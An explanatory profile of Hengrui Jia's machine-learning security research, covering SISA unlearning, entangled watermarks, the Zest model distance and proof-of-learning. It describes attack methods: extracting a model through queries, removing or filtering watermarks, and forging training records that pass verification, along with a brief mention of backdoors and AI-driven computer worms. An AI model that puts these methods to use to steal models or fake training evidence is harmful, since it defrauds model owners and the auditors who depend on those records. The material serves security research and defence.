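# Hengrui Jia on proof-of-learning, machine unlearning and verifying model training

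## 2019–2022: Deleting training data and recognising a copied model

Hengrui (Nick) Jia is a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules. Jia is a PhD student in Nicolas Papernot's group, the CleverHans Lab, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. According to Jia's homepage, the research is about which risks come with the benefits of machine learning, who or what is responsible for them, and how people can reduce them. Jia is due to join the National University of Singapore in 2027 as a Presidential Young Professor of computer science. Jia is also a joint first author of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on how AI agents change the threat from self-spreading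 malicious software.

Most of Jia's papers address the middle part of that question. To hold anyone responsible for a model, a court or a customer has to know who trained it, on which data, and whether the developer later removed any of that data. A finished model contains no record of this. The papers in this section deal with people who want their data removed from a model and owners who suspect that a rival's model is a copy of theirs. Proof-of-learning, the 2021 scheme for documenting a training run, was developed alongside them.

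### How training works, and how someone copies a model

The models in these papers are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units. Each unit takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In each training step, the training program draws a small batch of examples, perhaps 32, measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. During a long run, developers usually save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints.

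Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an example in the first batch affects all later steps, and nobody has a practical way to subtract its effect afterwards. Training also involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the batches. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different weights, so a difference in weights does not prove that the models were trained on different data.

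In model extraction, an attacker copies a model without access to its weights by training a new one on its answers. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes the usual setting, in which a company lets customers query a model over the internet and the attacker can see its predictions but not its internals. The attacker gathers unlabelled inputs, has the victim's model label them, and trains a substitute on the result. The substitute has its own weights, so comparing them with the original's does not expose the theft.

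### SISA: deletion by retraining a small part

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased. If a company has already trained a model on that data, deleting the file does not remove the data's influence on the model's weights. Machine unlearning is the removal of that influence. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang introduced the idea with a method for models that depend on their training data only through a small number of sums. The method subtracts the person's contribution from those sums and updates the model, but it relies on a structure that neural networks do not have.

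*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets out a method for unlearning training data in neural networks. Jia was one of six student authors who contributed equally, with Lucas Bourtoule, Varun Chandrasekaran, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Adelin Travers and Baiwu Zhang. David Lie and Papernot were the senior authors, and the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. Under the paper's definition, unlearning succeeds only if training with a data point and then unlearning it gives the same probability distribution over models as never training on the point. Differential privacy, which caps the influence of any single example, does not meet this definition because the cap is always above zero in a model that learns anything.

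Retraining from scratch without the point meets the definition, at great expense. The method of Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA, keeps the retraining and shrinks the part that needs it. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

- **Sharded.** The developer splits the training data at random into separate shards, so that each data point sits in exactly one of them.
- **Isolated.** Each shard gets its own model, and the models exchange no updates during training.
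- **Sliced.** Within a shard, training begins on a first slice of the data. The developer saves a checkpoint, adds the second slice, trains on both, saves again, and carries on until the whole shard is in.
- **Aggregated.** To answer a query, all the models predict and the majority label wins.

To delete a data point, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain it, returns to the last checkpoint saved before that slice was added, and repeats the training from there without the point. The deletion is exact because nothing that remains depends on the deleted data. The other models never trained on it, the checkpoint predates it, and the majority vote that combines the models has no learned weights. Slicing requires a model that can continue training from a saved state. Decision trees cannot, because new data may change the first split, but sharding still works for them.

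Suppose there are 20 shards. One deletion touches one shard, so the developer retrains a twentieth of the system. Twenty deletions handled together usually touch fewer than 20 shards, because some fall into the same one. The probability that a given shard is untouched is 19/20 after one random deletion and (19/20)^20, or about 0.36, after twenty. The expected number of shards to retrain is 20(1 − (1 − 1/20)^20), or about 12.8. With N data points, S shards and K deletions, Bourtoule and colleagues put the expected number of points to retrain at N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K. The advantage of sharding shrinks quickly as K grows. At 60 requests, the formula implies that only about one of the 20 shards is untouched, which fits their finding that sharding gives no gain once requests exceed about three times the number of shards.

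Slicing gives an expected speed-up of at most 1.5 times for a single deletion, however fine the slices, because the developer must still repeat at least two thirds of the shard's training on average. The late stages of training take the most computation because they run over nearly the whole shard, and almost every deletion forces the developer to repeat them. Slicing also requires disk space for the checkpoints.

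Bourtoule and colleagues report that SISA, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on Purchase (shopping records), 2.45 times faster on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories). They calculated these speed-ups from the number of examples that go through training again, and separate timing runs confirmed that training time is proportional to that number. The speed-ups are not a ranking of how well the method suits each task, because the tests used 8, 18 and 39 deletion requests respectively, the same 0.003% of each dataset. By the formula above, those requests touch about 6.7, 12.1 and 17.3 of the 20 shards. On a smaller version of ImageNet with only 4 requests, SISA was 8.01 times faster.

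The loss of accuracy does depend on the difficulty of the task. It stayed under 2 percentage points on Purchase and SVHN but was severe on ImageNet. The paper's introduction reports an ImageNet loss of 19.45 points in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses). The evaluation section reports an average loss of 16.14 points with majority voting, and 11.77 when the models' full lists of confidences are averaged instead. The loss is this large because splitting the data into 20 shards leaves each model about 64 photographs per category. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduces the loss considerably. When models trained on ImageNet were adapted to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, using ten shards lowered top-1 accuracy by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1 point. This approach assumes that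 nobody asks for deletion from the data used to train the starting model.

Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google figures on the right to be forgotten, which suggest that people would ask to delete about one data point in a million, well within the range where SISA is useful. They also tried grouping the data of people more likely to request deletion, using a model of residents in three countries with different attitudes to privacy. This reduced the number of points to retrain on, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

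Others have since found limits to the method. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises the amount of retraining needed when requests hit several shards at once, which follows from the arithmetic above. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee of exact deletion holds if people choose their deletions without regard to the models that the developer has released. If they decide what to withdraw after looking at a model, the guarantee needs a modified scheme in which the developer draws the shards independently of one another. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) presents a variant intended to remove a whole category of data.

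Bourtoule and colleagues also assume an honest developer. They suggest that an authority could audit the code, but a user who receives only the new model cannot confirm that the retraining took place. From 2021 on, Jia studied whether anyone can audit a deletion as a separate question.

### A watermark that survives copying

An owner whose model is open to queries can try to prevent extraction by revealing less, for example by returning only a label or adding noise, but this also gives paying customers worse answers. Watermarking leaves the answers alone and aims to prove the theft later. The owner trains the model to give a secret, unexpected response to certain unusual inputs, such as the label "9" for a handwritten 1 with a small white square in the corner. If a rival's model does the same, the owner has evidence of copying.

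*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, 2020; published at USENIX Security 2021) explains why ordinary watermarks do not survive extraction. Its smallest example is a model that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a watermark by training the model to output 1 whenever the second number is −1. A thief who copies the model by querying it with ordinary inputs never tries −1. In the example, the copy matched the real task almost perfectly but output 0 at −1, so the watermark was lost without the thief trying to remove it. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, largely separate units responded to watermarked and normal images. The model had in effect split into two parts, and extraction copies only the part that ordinary queries use.

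Their remedy is to make the same units handle both tasks, using the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how thoroughly two groups of points mix. For each point, the loss divides its total closeness to the other members of its own group by its total closeness to all the other points, where closeness falls off exponentially with squared distance. The loss is the negative logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the points. It is low when each group forms its own cluster and high when the groups overlap. Here the two groups are the watermarked inputs and genuine examples of the label that the owner has assigned to them, and the distances are between the activity patterns that both groups produce in the network's layers.

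Training normally minimises the classification error alone. Jia and colleagues minimise the classification error minus κ times the sum of the soft nearest neighbour loss over the layers, where the owner picks κ. Subtracting this loss makes training increase the mixing. Training alternates between several normal batches, with κ at zero, and one batch of watermarked and genuine examples, with κ above zero. A thief who copies how the model handles real 9s then also copies much of how it handles marked 1s.

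To test this, Jia and colleagues extracted each model by having it label its own training data, which favours the thief by assuming access to that data. The table shows how often the copy still gave the owner's secret label, after subtracting the rate for a model with no watermark. The last column shows how much accuracy the owner lost compared with using the ordinary watermark.

| Task | Ordinary watermark in the copy | Entangled watermark in the copy | Accuracy cost (points) |
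|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| Clothing images, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| Spoken words (Speech Commands) | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 |
| Small photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 |

The average drop of 0.81 points comes mostly from one network. To claim ownership, the owner queries the suspect model with watermarked inputs and statistically tests whether the success rate is higher than chance would produce. Above a success rate of about 23%, 30 queries are enough for 95% confidence, while the lowest rate in the table requires just under 100. Results varied a lot between runs. The CIFAR-10 figure has a spread of 12 points either way, so an unlucky owner could need far more queries.

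Jia and colleagues then attacked their own scheme. Pruning rarely used units, a standard way to remove hidden behaviour, did not reduce the watermark below 20% until the copy had lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy. A thief who knows the method and correctly guesses which two categories the owner linked can remove the watermark almost completely, reducing it from 41.6% to 0.08% on handwritten digits. With ten categories, however, the thief has 90 ordered pairs to try and must train a new model for each. The owner must therefore keep the settings secret, like a cryptographic key, and a thief who learns the trigger defeats the scheme outright.

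In the more worrying attack, which takes little effort, a thief puts a filter in front of the copy that catches unusual inputs and answers them at random. One such filter caught 99.9% of the watermarked clothing images and lowered the copy's accuracy by 7 points. Jia and colleagues count this as a defeat for the thief because the copy is now worse, but that depends on the market. Someone who paid nothing for the training data might well accept the lower accuracy in exchange for a copy the owner can't identify. The watermarking method also requires 1.5 to 2 times as much training data, and Jia and colleagues left scaling it to harder tasks as an open problem.

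### Comparing two models after the fact

A watermark helps an owner only if they planted it before releasing the model. In *A Zest of LIME*, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, Jia, Chen, Jonas Guan, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot instead ask how similar two finished models are. Comparing weights works only if the models have the same architecture, meaning the same layout of layers and units, and a thief can choose a different one. Comparing predictions works for any pair, but the result depends heavily on which inputs are used.

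Their method, Zest, builds on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a tool for explaining single predictions. Even a complicated model often behaves roughly linearly close to a single input. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes the procedure. Zest takes a set of reference inputs, makes many altered versions of each, and queries the model on them. For each reference input, it fits a simple linear model to the answers, whose coefficients record how much each part of the input matters to the prediction. Zest joins the coefficients from all the reference inputs into a signature. It does the same for the second model and computes the cosine distance between the signatures, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers but not on their overall size. Because the signatures describe only how the models behave around the reference inputs,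 Zest can compare models with different architectures.

The distance between two models is hard to interpret without a baseline. The instructions in *Zest-Model-Distance*, the code that accompanies the paper, recommend training at least five pairs of unrelated models with the same architectures and datasets as the two in dispute, then dividing the disputed distance by the average for those pairs. A ratio below 1 counts as a sign that one model derives from the other. But because 1 represents the average for unrelated pairs, some of them will also fall below it, so a ratio of 0.95 is weak evidence. The survey similarly criticises all tests of this kind because their results are sensitive to the choice of threshold.

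Jia and colleagues tested Zest on detecting stolen models and detecting machine unlearning, and report that it works for both. *Bad Citrus* (2022), a study of whether attackers could use model distances to reduce the effort an attack takes, provides some outside evidence. With Zest's cosine distance, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same architecture family in 9 cases out of 10. The sample is small, and it tests for similar architecture rather than theft. The result also suggests that two honest developers who choose similar architectures may end up with similar signatures, which Zest's baseline of unrelated pairs is meant to correct for. *ModelGiF* (2023) proposes another distance between models and applies it to the same two problems. Jia has also kept using Zest. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), Jia, Wyllie and colleagues use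 it to compare the models that several cloud servers return for the same job, to find a server that has tampered with the training.

An owner who uses an entangled watermark must plan ahead, do extra training and keep the watermark secret, but then needs only 30 to 100 queries in a dispute. Zest requires no preparation, but by default it sends the suspect model 128,000 queries (128 reference inputs with 1,000 altered versions of each), and whoever brings the claim must also train the reference pairs. In *Bad Citrus*, halving the number of reference inputs left the order of the distances much the same, so there is room to use fewer queries. A rival who controls access to the suspect model could still notice queries on that scale and block them.

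Jia later worked with Pratyush Maini, Papernot and Adam Dziedzic to apply after-the-fact testing to large language models. Their paper *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes how a trusted arbiter could test whether a particular dataset was used to train a model, if it had access to more than the model's text answers.

Even when two models match perfectly, Zest cannot show which came first, and more queries would not help. The distance from model A to model B equals the distance from B to A, so a thief can use the same evidence to accuse the owner. Determining which model came first requires evidence from the training itself.

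## 2021: How proof-of-learning works

Proof-of-learning is a way of collecting evidence during training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that whoever trains a model keep a log detailed enough for someone else to re-run parts of the training and compare the results. Jia and Mohammad Yaghini led the work jointly, with Choquette-Choo, Natalie Dullerud, Anvith Thudi, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2021. The prover claims to have trained the model, and the verifier checks that claim.

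### Two purposes and two cost conditions

In a dispute over ownership, the prover is the developer who claims the model, and the verifier is a court or another trusted arbiter. Watermarks and Zest are ways to detect signs of copying in finished models, whereas a training record is evidence that the developer did the work of making the model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, compare this with owning a car because you paid for it, with computation taking the place of money.

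The scheme's other purpose is to check outsourced training. Here the prover is a hired machine, and the verifier is the model's owner, who checks that the machine did its share of the training steps correctly. Without this check, one faulty or malicious machine can ruin a shared run by returning wrong updates.

Proof-of-learning borrows from proof-of-work, the method Bitcoin uses, in which a participant solves a puzzle that takes a lot of computation and anyone can quickly check the answer. In proof-of-learning, the computation is the training the developer would do anyway, so the developer's only extra work is keeping the log. Checking takes more work than in Bitcoin because the verifier has to repeat some of the training.

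Jia and colleagues compare the resources needed to train the model (C_T), check the record (C_V) and fake a record (C_A). They require that, on average, C_V ≤ C_T and C_T ≤ C_A. The second condition is the security claim. It allows a thief to retrain the stolen model in full, because the theft then saves nothing. A spoof is a false record that passes the check and takes fewer resources than honest training. Jia and colleagues assume that the thief has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the whole training dataset, and can alter the data, but lacks the random choices of the original run, such as the order of the batches.

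### What the prover records

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The prover logs four things as training proceeds:

- **Weights.** The prover saves a checkpoint every k steps.
- **Data order.** For each step, the log lists which data points were in the batch.
- **Data hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and any change to the data changes it.
- **Settings.** These include the architecture, the loss function and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

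The published *Proof-of-Learning* code also saves the optimiser's internal state with each checkpoint. Common training methods carry over a running average of earlier updates, so a verifier who had only the weights would get a different result.

After training, the prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp or on a public ledger. Encryption prevents a thief from copying the record, and the timestamp prevents anyone from falsely claiming to have published it first. A prover whose data is private can publish only hashes of the data points and hand over the points themselves if a dispute arises. The hashes prevent a dishonest prover from publishing a false record and later inventing data to fit it.

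### Checking the starting weights

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record and looks first at the starting weights. If it didn't check these weights, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, submit a genuine record of those steps and claim that the first checkpoint was a lucky random start.

Developers draw starting weights from a few standard probability distributions, and the prover must name one from a public list. The verifier then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure the largest gap between the distribution of each layer's starting weights and the named distribution. If the gap in any layer is too large to attribute to chance (a p-value below 0.01), the verifier rejects the record.

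The test detects training within a few steps. On average, ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers, failed after 7 training steps, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. Both were still barely better than guessing at that point. The test can also reject honest provers. If the verifier tests 20 layers separately at the 0.01 level, a truly random start fails at least one test about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20), so deep networks need a lower p-value threshold.

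Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. The record must then come with a proof-of-learning for that model, and so on back to a random start. The probability that an honest chain passes is the product of the probabilities for its links. If each link passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 90% of the time. Jia and colleagues list this falling probability as a limit on very long chains.

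### Why the check goes step by step

Even an honest prover would fail the simplest check, which is to repeat the whole run and see whether it ends at the same model. Two runs with the same starting weights, batches and settings drift apart because computers round the result of almost every calculation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that graphics chips split long sums into many parts, and different chips add the parts in different orders.

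Jia and colleagues write a training step as

W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L(W_t) + z_t

where W_t stands for the weights after t steps, η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and z_t is the noise from hardware and low-level software. Assuming that the noise at each step is independent and follows the same distribution, they prove that the entropy of the run grows linearly with the number of steps. Entropy here measures how many paths the training could take, and linear growth in entropy means exponential growth in the number of paths. The theorem does not settle how far apart the final weights end up, since many paths could lead to nearly the same place.

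To answer that question, they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs each, then re-ran the training from recorded checkpoints. The reproduction error is the distance between a recorded checkpoint and the one the verifier gets by repeating the same steps. They divided it by the distance between two models trained independently on the same data, so a value near 1 means the repeat is about as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. The table gives the largest errors that *Proof-of-Learning* reports, using l2 (straight-line) distance.

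| Model and data | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic operations | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.955 | 0.569 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.002 |

Repeating the whole CIFAR-10 run produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Deterministic operations, a software mode that removes some of the randomness, reduced the error on ResNet-20 but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They made no difference on ResNet-50. When the verifier restarted each step from the recorded weights, the noise could not build up and the error almost vanished. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, explain that the team created and checked the records on two different machines.

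Engineers have since learned to remove much of this noise. Jia and colleagues expected most of it to disappear with random number generators whose output depends only on a seed and a position. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, use such a generator for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They also had to fix the order of every sum and the treatment of numbers very close to zero. An auditor can replay any step of OPEN-1B's training on a different kind of chip and get exactly the same bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, as deterministic from end to end. A verifier who can reproduce steps exactly does not need to tolerate any error.

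The noise was useful in the original scheme because it made the checkpoints unpredictable. Jia and colleagues therefore treat them as a secret that only the real trainer holds. If a run is exactly reproducible, anyone who knows the data, the seed and the settings can regenerate its record, though only by repeating the whole training.

### Re-running the largest updates

Re-running everything between the checkpoints would cost as much as training, so the verifier re-runs only Q stretches of k steps per epoch. For each epoch, the verifier:

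1. measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and ranks these updates by size;
2. takes the Q largest, obtains the data for them and compares it with the hashes;
3. loads the checkpoint before each of these updates and repeats the k steps with the recorded batches and settings;
4. measures the distance from the result to the next recorded checkpoint, and rejects the record if it exceeds the tolerance.

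Jia and colleagues choose to verify the largest updates because honest training tends to move in small steps, while a forger who takes shortcuts has to make a large jump at some point.

The tolerance must be above the largest error that honest training produces and well below the distance between unrelated models. In their blog post, Jia and colleagues set it at about a hundredth of that distance. The published code is looser, with a default l2 tolerance of 10, about 14% of the 71.4 distance between unrelated CIFAR-10 models. Longer intervals between checkpoints produce larger errors and need a larger tolerance, which also allows a forger larger errors. Fang and colleagues stress that the verifier, not the prover, should choose the interval k.

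### What a check costs

The experiments used 390 steps per epoch for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. The prover stores 78,000/k checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs 200 × Q × k steps. Each data point appears about once per epoch, so the probability that the verifier needs it in a given epoch is Qk/390. Over the whole check, the expected share of the dataset that the prover reveals is 1 − (1 − Qk/390)^200. With Q = 1, this gives:

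| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints stored | Steps re-run | Share of training repeated | Share of data revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 7,800 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 390 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% | 100% |

Many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, which corresponds to k = 390. Jia and colleagues emphasise that the reproduction error at this interval is still well below that of a full repeat, so the prover needs no extra storage. But each epoch then contains only one stretch, so the verifier cannot select a subset and has to repeat the entire run. This only just meets the first condition on computation, which allows verification to take as much as training. With the code's defaults, k = 100 and Q = 2, the verifier repeats about half the training.

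Reducing k from 390 to 39 cuts the verifier's work to a tenth but requires the prover to store ten times as many checkpoints. A ResNet-20 checkpoint holds about 270,000 weights, or roughly 1 megabyte, so 2,000 of them take up about 2 gigabytes. For a model the size of OPEN-1B, the same number of checkpoints would take up about 13 terabytes.

Checking only part of a training run can also miss small changes. Donaghy and colleagues object that proof-of-learning verifies training only with some probability, and a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They want many independent auditors to replay individual training steps of OPEN-1B until together they have covered the whole run.

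### Why forging a record seemed as costly as training

Jia and colleagues first considered a thief who works backwards from the stolen weights, finding the weights before the last step, then the ones before those, until they reach a plausible random start. Each step back means solving

W_{t−1} − W_t − η∇L(W_{t−1}) = 0

for W_{t−1}. The unknown weights also appear inside the gradient, and nobody knows a formula for the solution in a neural network. The thief has to guess, compute the gradient at the guess and correct it. Computing one gradient is most of the work of a training step, so a step back costs at least about as much as a step forward. In tests on LeNet5, a small network for recognising digits, going backwards took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training.

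Taking fewer, larger steps back did not help, because errors grew quickly at learning rates above 0.0001. When Jia and colleagues reversed 50 steps of ResNet-20 training, the resulting record had a normalised error of 0.048, compared with 0.001 for honest single steps. Its starting weights also failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

They conjectured that reversing training with numerical root-finding methods always takes at least as much computation as training, but they knew of no way to prove it. Even if the conjecture is true, it is narrower than the second condition on computation. A forger only has to keep the false record within the tolerance at the steps that the verifier re-runs, and doesn't have to solve the equation or retrace a real path. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later used that weakness to build spoofs that take little computation, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More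 Broken Than You Think*.

A thief can also work forwards and splice two genuine records. The thief briefly trains a new model from a random start to get a valid beginning, then fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch to get a valid end. The only false step in the spliced record is the jump from the new model to the stolen one. A verifier who re-ran 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But the jump is about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and far larger than any genuine step in the experiments, so checking the largest update in each epoch was enough to expose it.

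Jia and colleagues noticed a way around this check. A thief who knows Q can take Q genuine steps with a huge learning rate in each epoch, so that the verifier re-runs those steps and misses the jump. They suggest using a larger Q, adding random checks or testing the model's accuracy along the way, since such large steps would probably lower it.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with a statistical test of the gradients. The verifier uses a random number to choose which stretches to re-run. This number is generated only after the prover has committed to the checkpoints, so the prover cannot prepare for the checks. If the prover made up a fraction s of the record, m random checks find a false stretch with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)^m. Twenty checks would catch a record that is 10% false about 88% of the time, but they would miss a splice with one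 false stretch in 2,000 about 99% of the time. Random checks therefore work best as an addition to the largest-update check.

Jia and colleagues also considered a thief who steers a new run towards the stolen weights by adding a penalty for distance from them. The penalty would have to appear in the recorded settings, and the verifier accepts only known training methods. Hiding the penalty in altered training data did not work either. The penalty does not depend on the data, so the thief cannot use gradients to work out how to alter it, and gradient-free methods needed far more computation than training.

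### Limits that the paper acknowledges

The verifier has to see training data to re-run the steps, which may be unacceptable if the data is private. Even at k = 1, the prover in the example above reveals 40% of the data. Jia and colleagues suggest multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs but takes more computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover demonstrate that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The trainer proves that each step used data from a dataset fixed in advance, and can keep the choice of batches hidden. The method covers only the fine-tuning of a restricted set of weights.

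Storage is the second limit. Saving the weights with 16 bits each instead of 32 halves the size of the record and adds little error. Jia and colleagues also considered storing only hashes of the checkpoints, but a hash changes completely if one weight differs in its last digit, so the hashes of the verifier's slightly different weights would never match.

Nguyen and colleagues use hashes only to commit the prover to the checkpoints, and the verifier still compares actual weights. After each epoch, the prover publishes one hash covering all of that epoch's checkpoints, the verifier picks which stretches of training to check, and the prover deletes the other checkpoints. In tests on models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, this reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, their detection formula assumes that the verifier's choices stay secret until training ends, so revealing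 them after every epoch weakens the guarantee. The deletions would also prevent a court from picking new stretches to check years later.

Finally, a proof-of-learning cannot link a model to an extracted copy, because the thief trains the copy and can keep an accurate record of that training. The owner would need a watermark or a comparison such as Zest to show that the two models are related, and could then use the timestamp on the original's training record to show which came first.

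## 2021–2025: Forged training records and what they show

In August 2021, three months after Jia and colleagues presented proof-of-learning, a team at Zhejiang University in China reported that it could forge the proofs. Jia and colleagues had assumed that a thief might have the training data and be able to alter it, and the attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) relies on that ability. An adversarial example is an image with changes too slight for a person to see that make a model misclassify it. Zhang and colleagues made similarly slight changes to training images to control how a training step moves the weights. A thief with these altered images can invent checkpoints, and the verifier's re-run will still end close to them.

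Their first version failed because it took about as long as honest training on CIFAR-10 and its reproduction error was 0.28 of the distance between unrelated models, compared with 0.03 for the honest record. Two later versions worked if the length of the false record fell within the ranges in the table. Shorter records had larger errors than honest training, and longer ones took more time to make than the real record.

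| Data | Steps in the honest run | Steps in a successful spoof, second version | Steps in a successful spoof, third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ImageNet, 10 categories | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot catch these spoofs by requiring a minimum number of steps. Their conclusion is convincing for the ImageNet subset, where a spoof can be almost as long as the real record. On CIFAR-10, the longest spoof covers about 15 passes through the data, while the honest run made 200, so a verifier might well become suspicious.

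They also split CIFAR-10 into two sets with no images in common. The honest prover trained on one and the forger used the other. The spoof still passed, so a thief needs similar data but not the original training images.

### The 2022 reply

Jia responded in a May 2022 blog post written with Congyu Fang, Chandrasekaran and Papernot. They conceded that the verifier accepts the prover's training settings without checking them, and that a forger can exploit the fixed tolerance and the rule for choosing which steps to re-run. But they disputed how much Zhang and colleagues had shown.

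One objection was that the attack let the thief choose k, the number of steps between checkpoints, when the verifier should choose it. With k = 10 instead of 100, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. This is a fair point about how to run the check but a weaker defence of the scheme as published, because the 2021 paper had recommended one checkpoint per epoch, or k = 390. A verifier following that advice would have been more lenient than the one Zhang and colleagues faced.

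Fang and colleagues also noticed that the errors Zhang and colleagues reported, even for honest records, were about a tenth the size of their own. They had seen errors that small only when one machine both created and checked the record, and inferred that Zhang and colleagues had done the same. They could not confirm this at the time because they did not have Zhang and colleagues' code. A real thief could not count on having the verifier's machine. Still, the objection affects the size of the errors more than the comparison between honest and false records, since Zhang and colleagues measured both in their own set-up.

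The reply still held that the prover could largely solve the problem by timestamping the record and publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself. The experiment with separate sets of images already gave reason to doubt this, and the team's next paper removed the forger's need for training data.

### Three assumptions behind the check

The most damaging results came from the scheme's own seven inventors, who all worked on *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, published at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, with Fang and Jia as joint first authors. Fang and colleagues reproduced one of the earlier attacks and found that it used more computation than necessary and depended on loose settings. Their own spoofs worked at any checkpoint interval and took less than a fortieth of the computation that attack needed.

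They trace the failures to the assumptions behind the check. Reproducibility means that repeating an honest step gives an error below a known bound. Representativeness means that if the checked steps are valid, so are the rest. Cheapness, despite its name, means that no one can forge a valid record with less work than training takes, even if they know the final weights.

Re-running a training step is not a safeguard if the tolerance is fixed, because the verifier then ignores how far the weights moved. Suppose the tolerance is 10 and a recorded update has size 1. If the verifier's re-run moves the weights by 1 in the opposite direction, they end up only 2 away from the recorded checkpoint, so the step passes, but this is no evidence that training produced the update.

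In the tests, the tolerance was 0.008 of the distance between unrelated models. False records stayed well within it at every step on both CIFAR datasets, even though the verifier re-ran everything. Making such a record takes at most about one forward pass (one run of the model on a batch) per checkpoint interval. Honest training takes about three per step, or 300 per interval when an interval is 100 steps (k = 100). Lowering the fixed tolerance enough to catch the forger risks rejecting honest provers too.

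Fang and colleagues prove that, for any chosen share of honest re-runs, each training step has a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. Given the distribution of a forger's updates, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted fakes below a chosen limit. If the second value is below the first, no tolerance can meet both requirements. Nobody knows how to calculate the best tolerance in practice, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the current state of the model.

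As a partial remedy, they propose a tolerance that scales with the update:

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here δ is the tolerance, g is the recorded update, g′ is the verifier's version of it and α is a constant. With α = 1, the error has to be smaller than both updates. The two updates and the error form a triangle in which the error is the shortest side, so the updates' directions must differ by less than 60 degrees. The example above now fails, since its error of 2 exceeds the update size of 1. In the experiments, this rule rejected both the new spoofs and those of Zhang and colleagues that exploit the tolerance. An honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs, so the rule does not reject updates just for being small. A 60-degree limit still lets forged updates deviate a lot, and Fang and colleagues do not claim that the rule is optimal.

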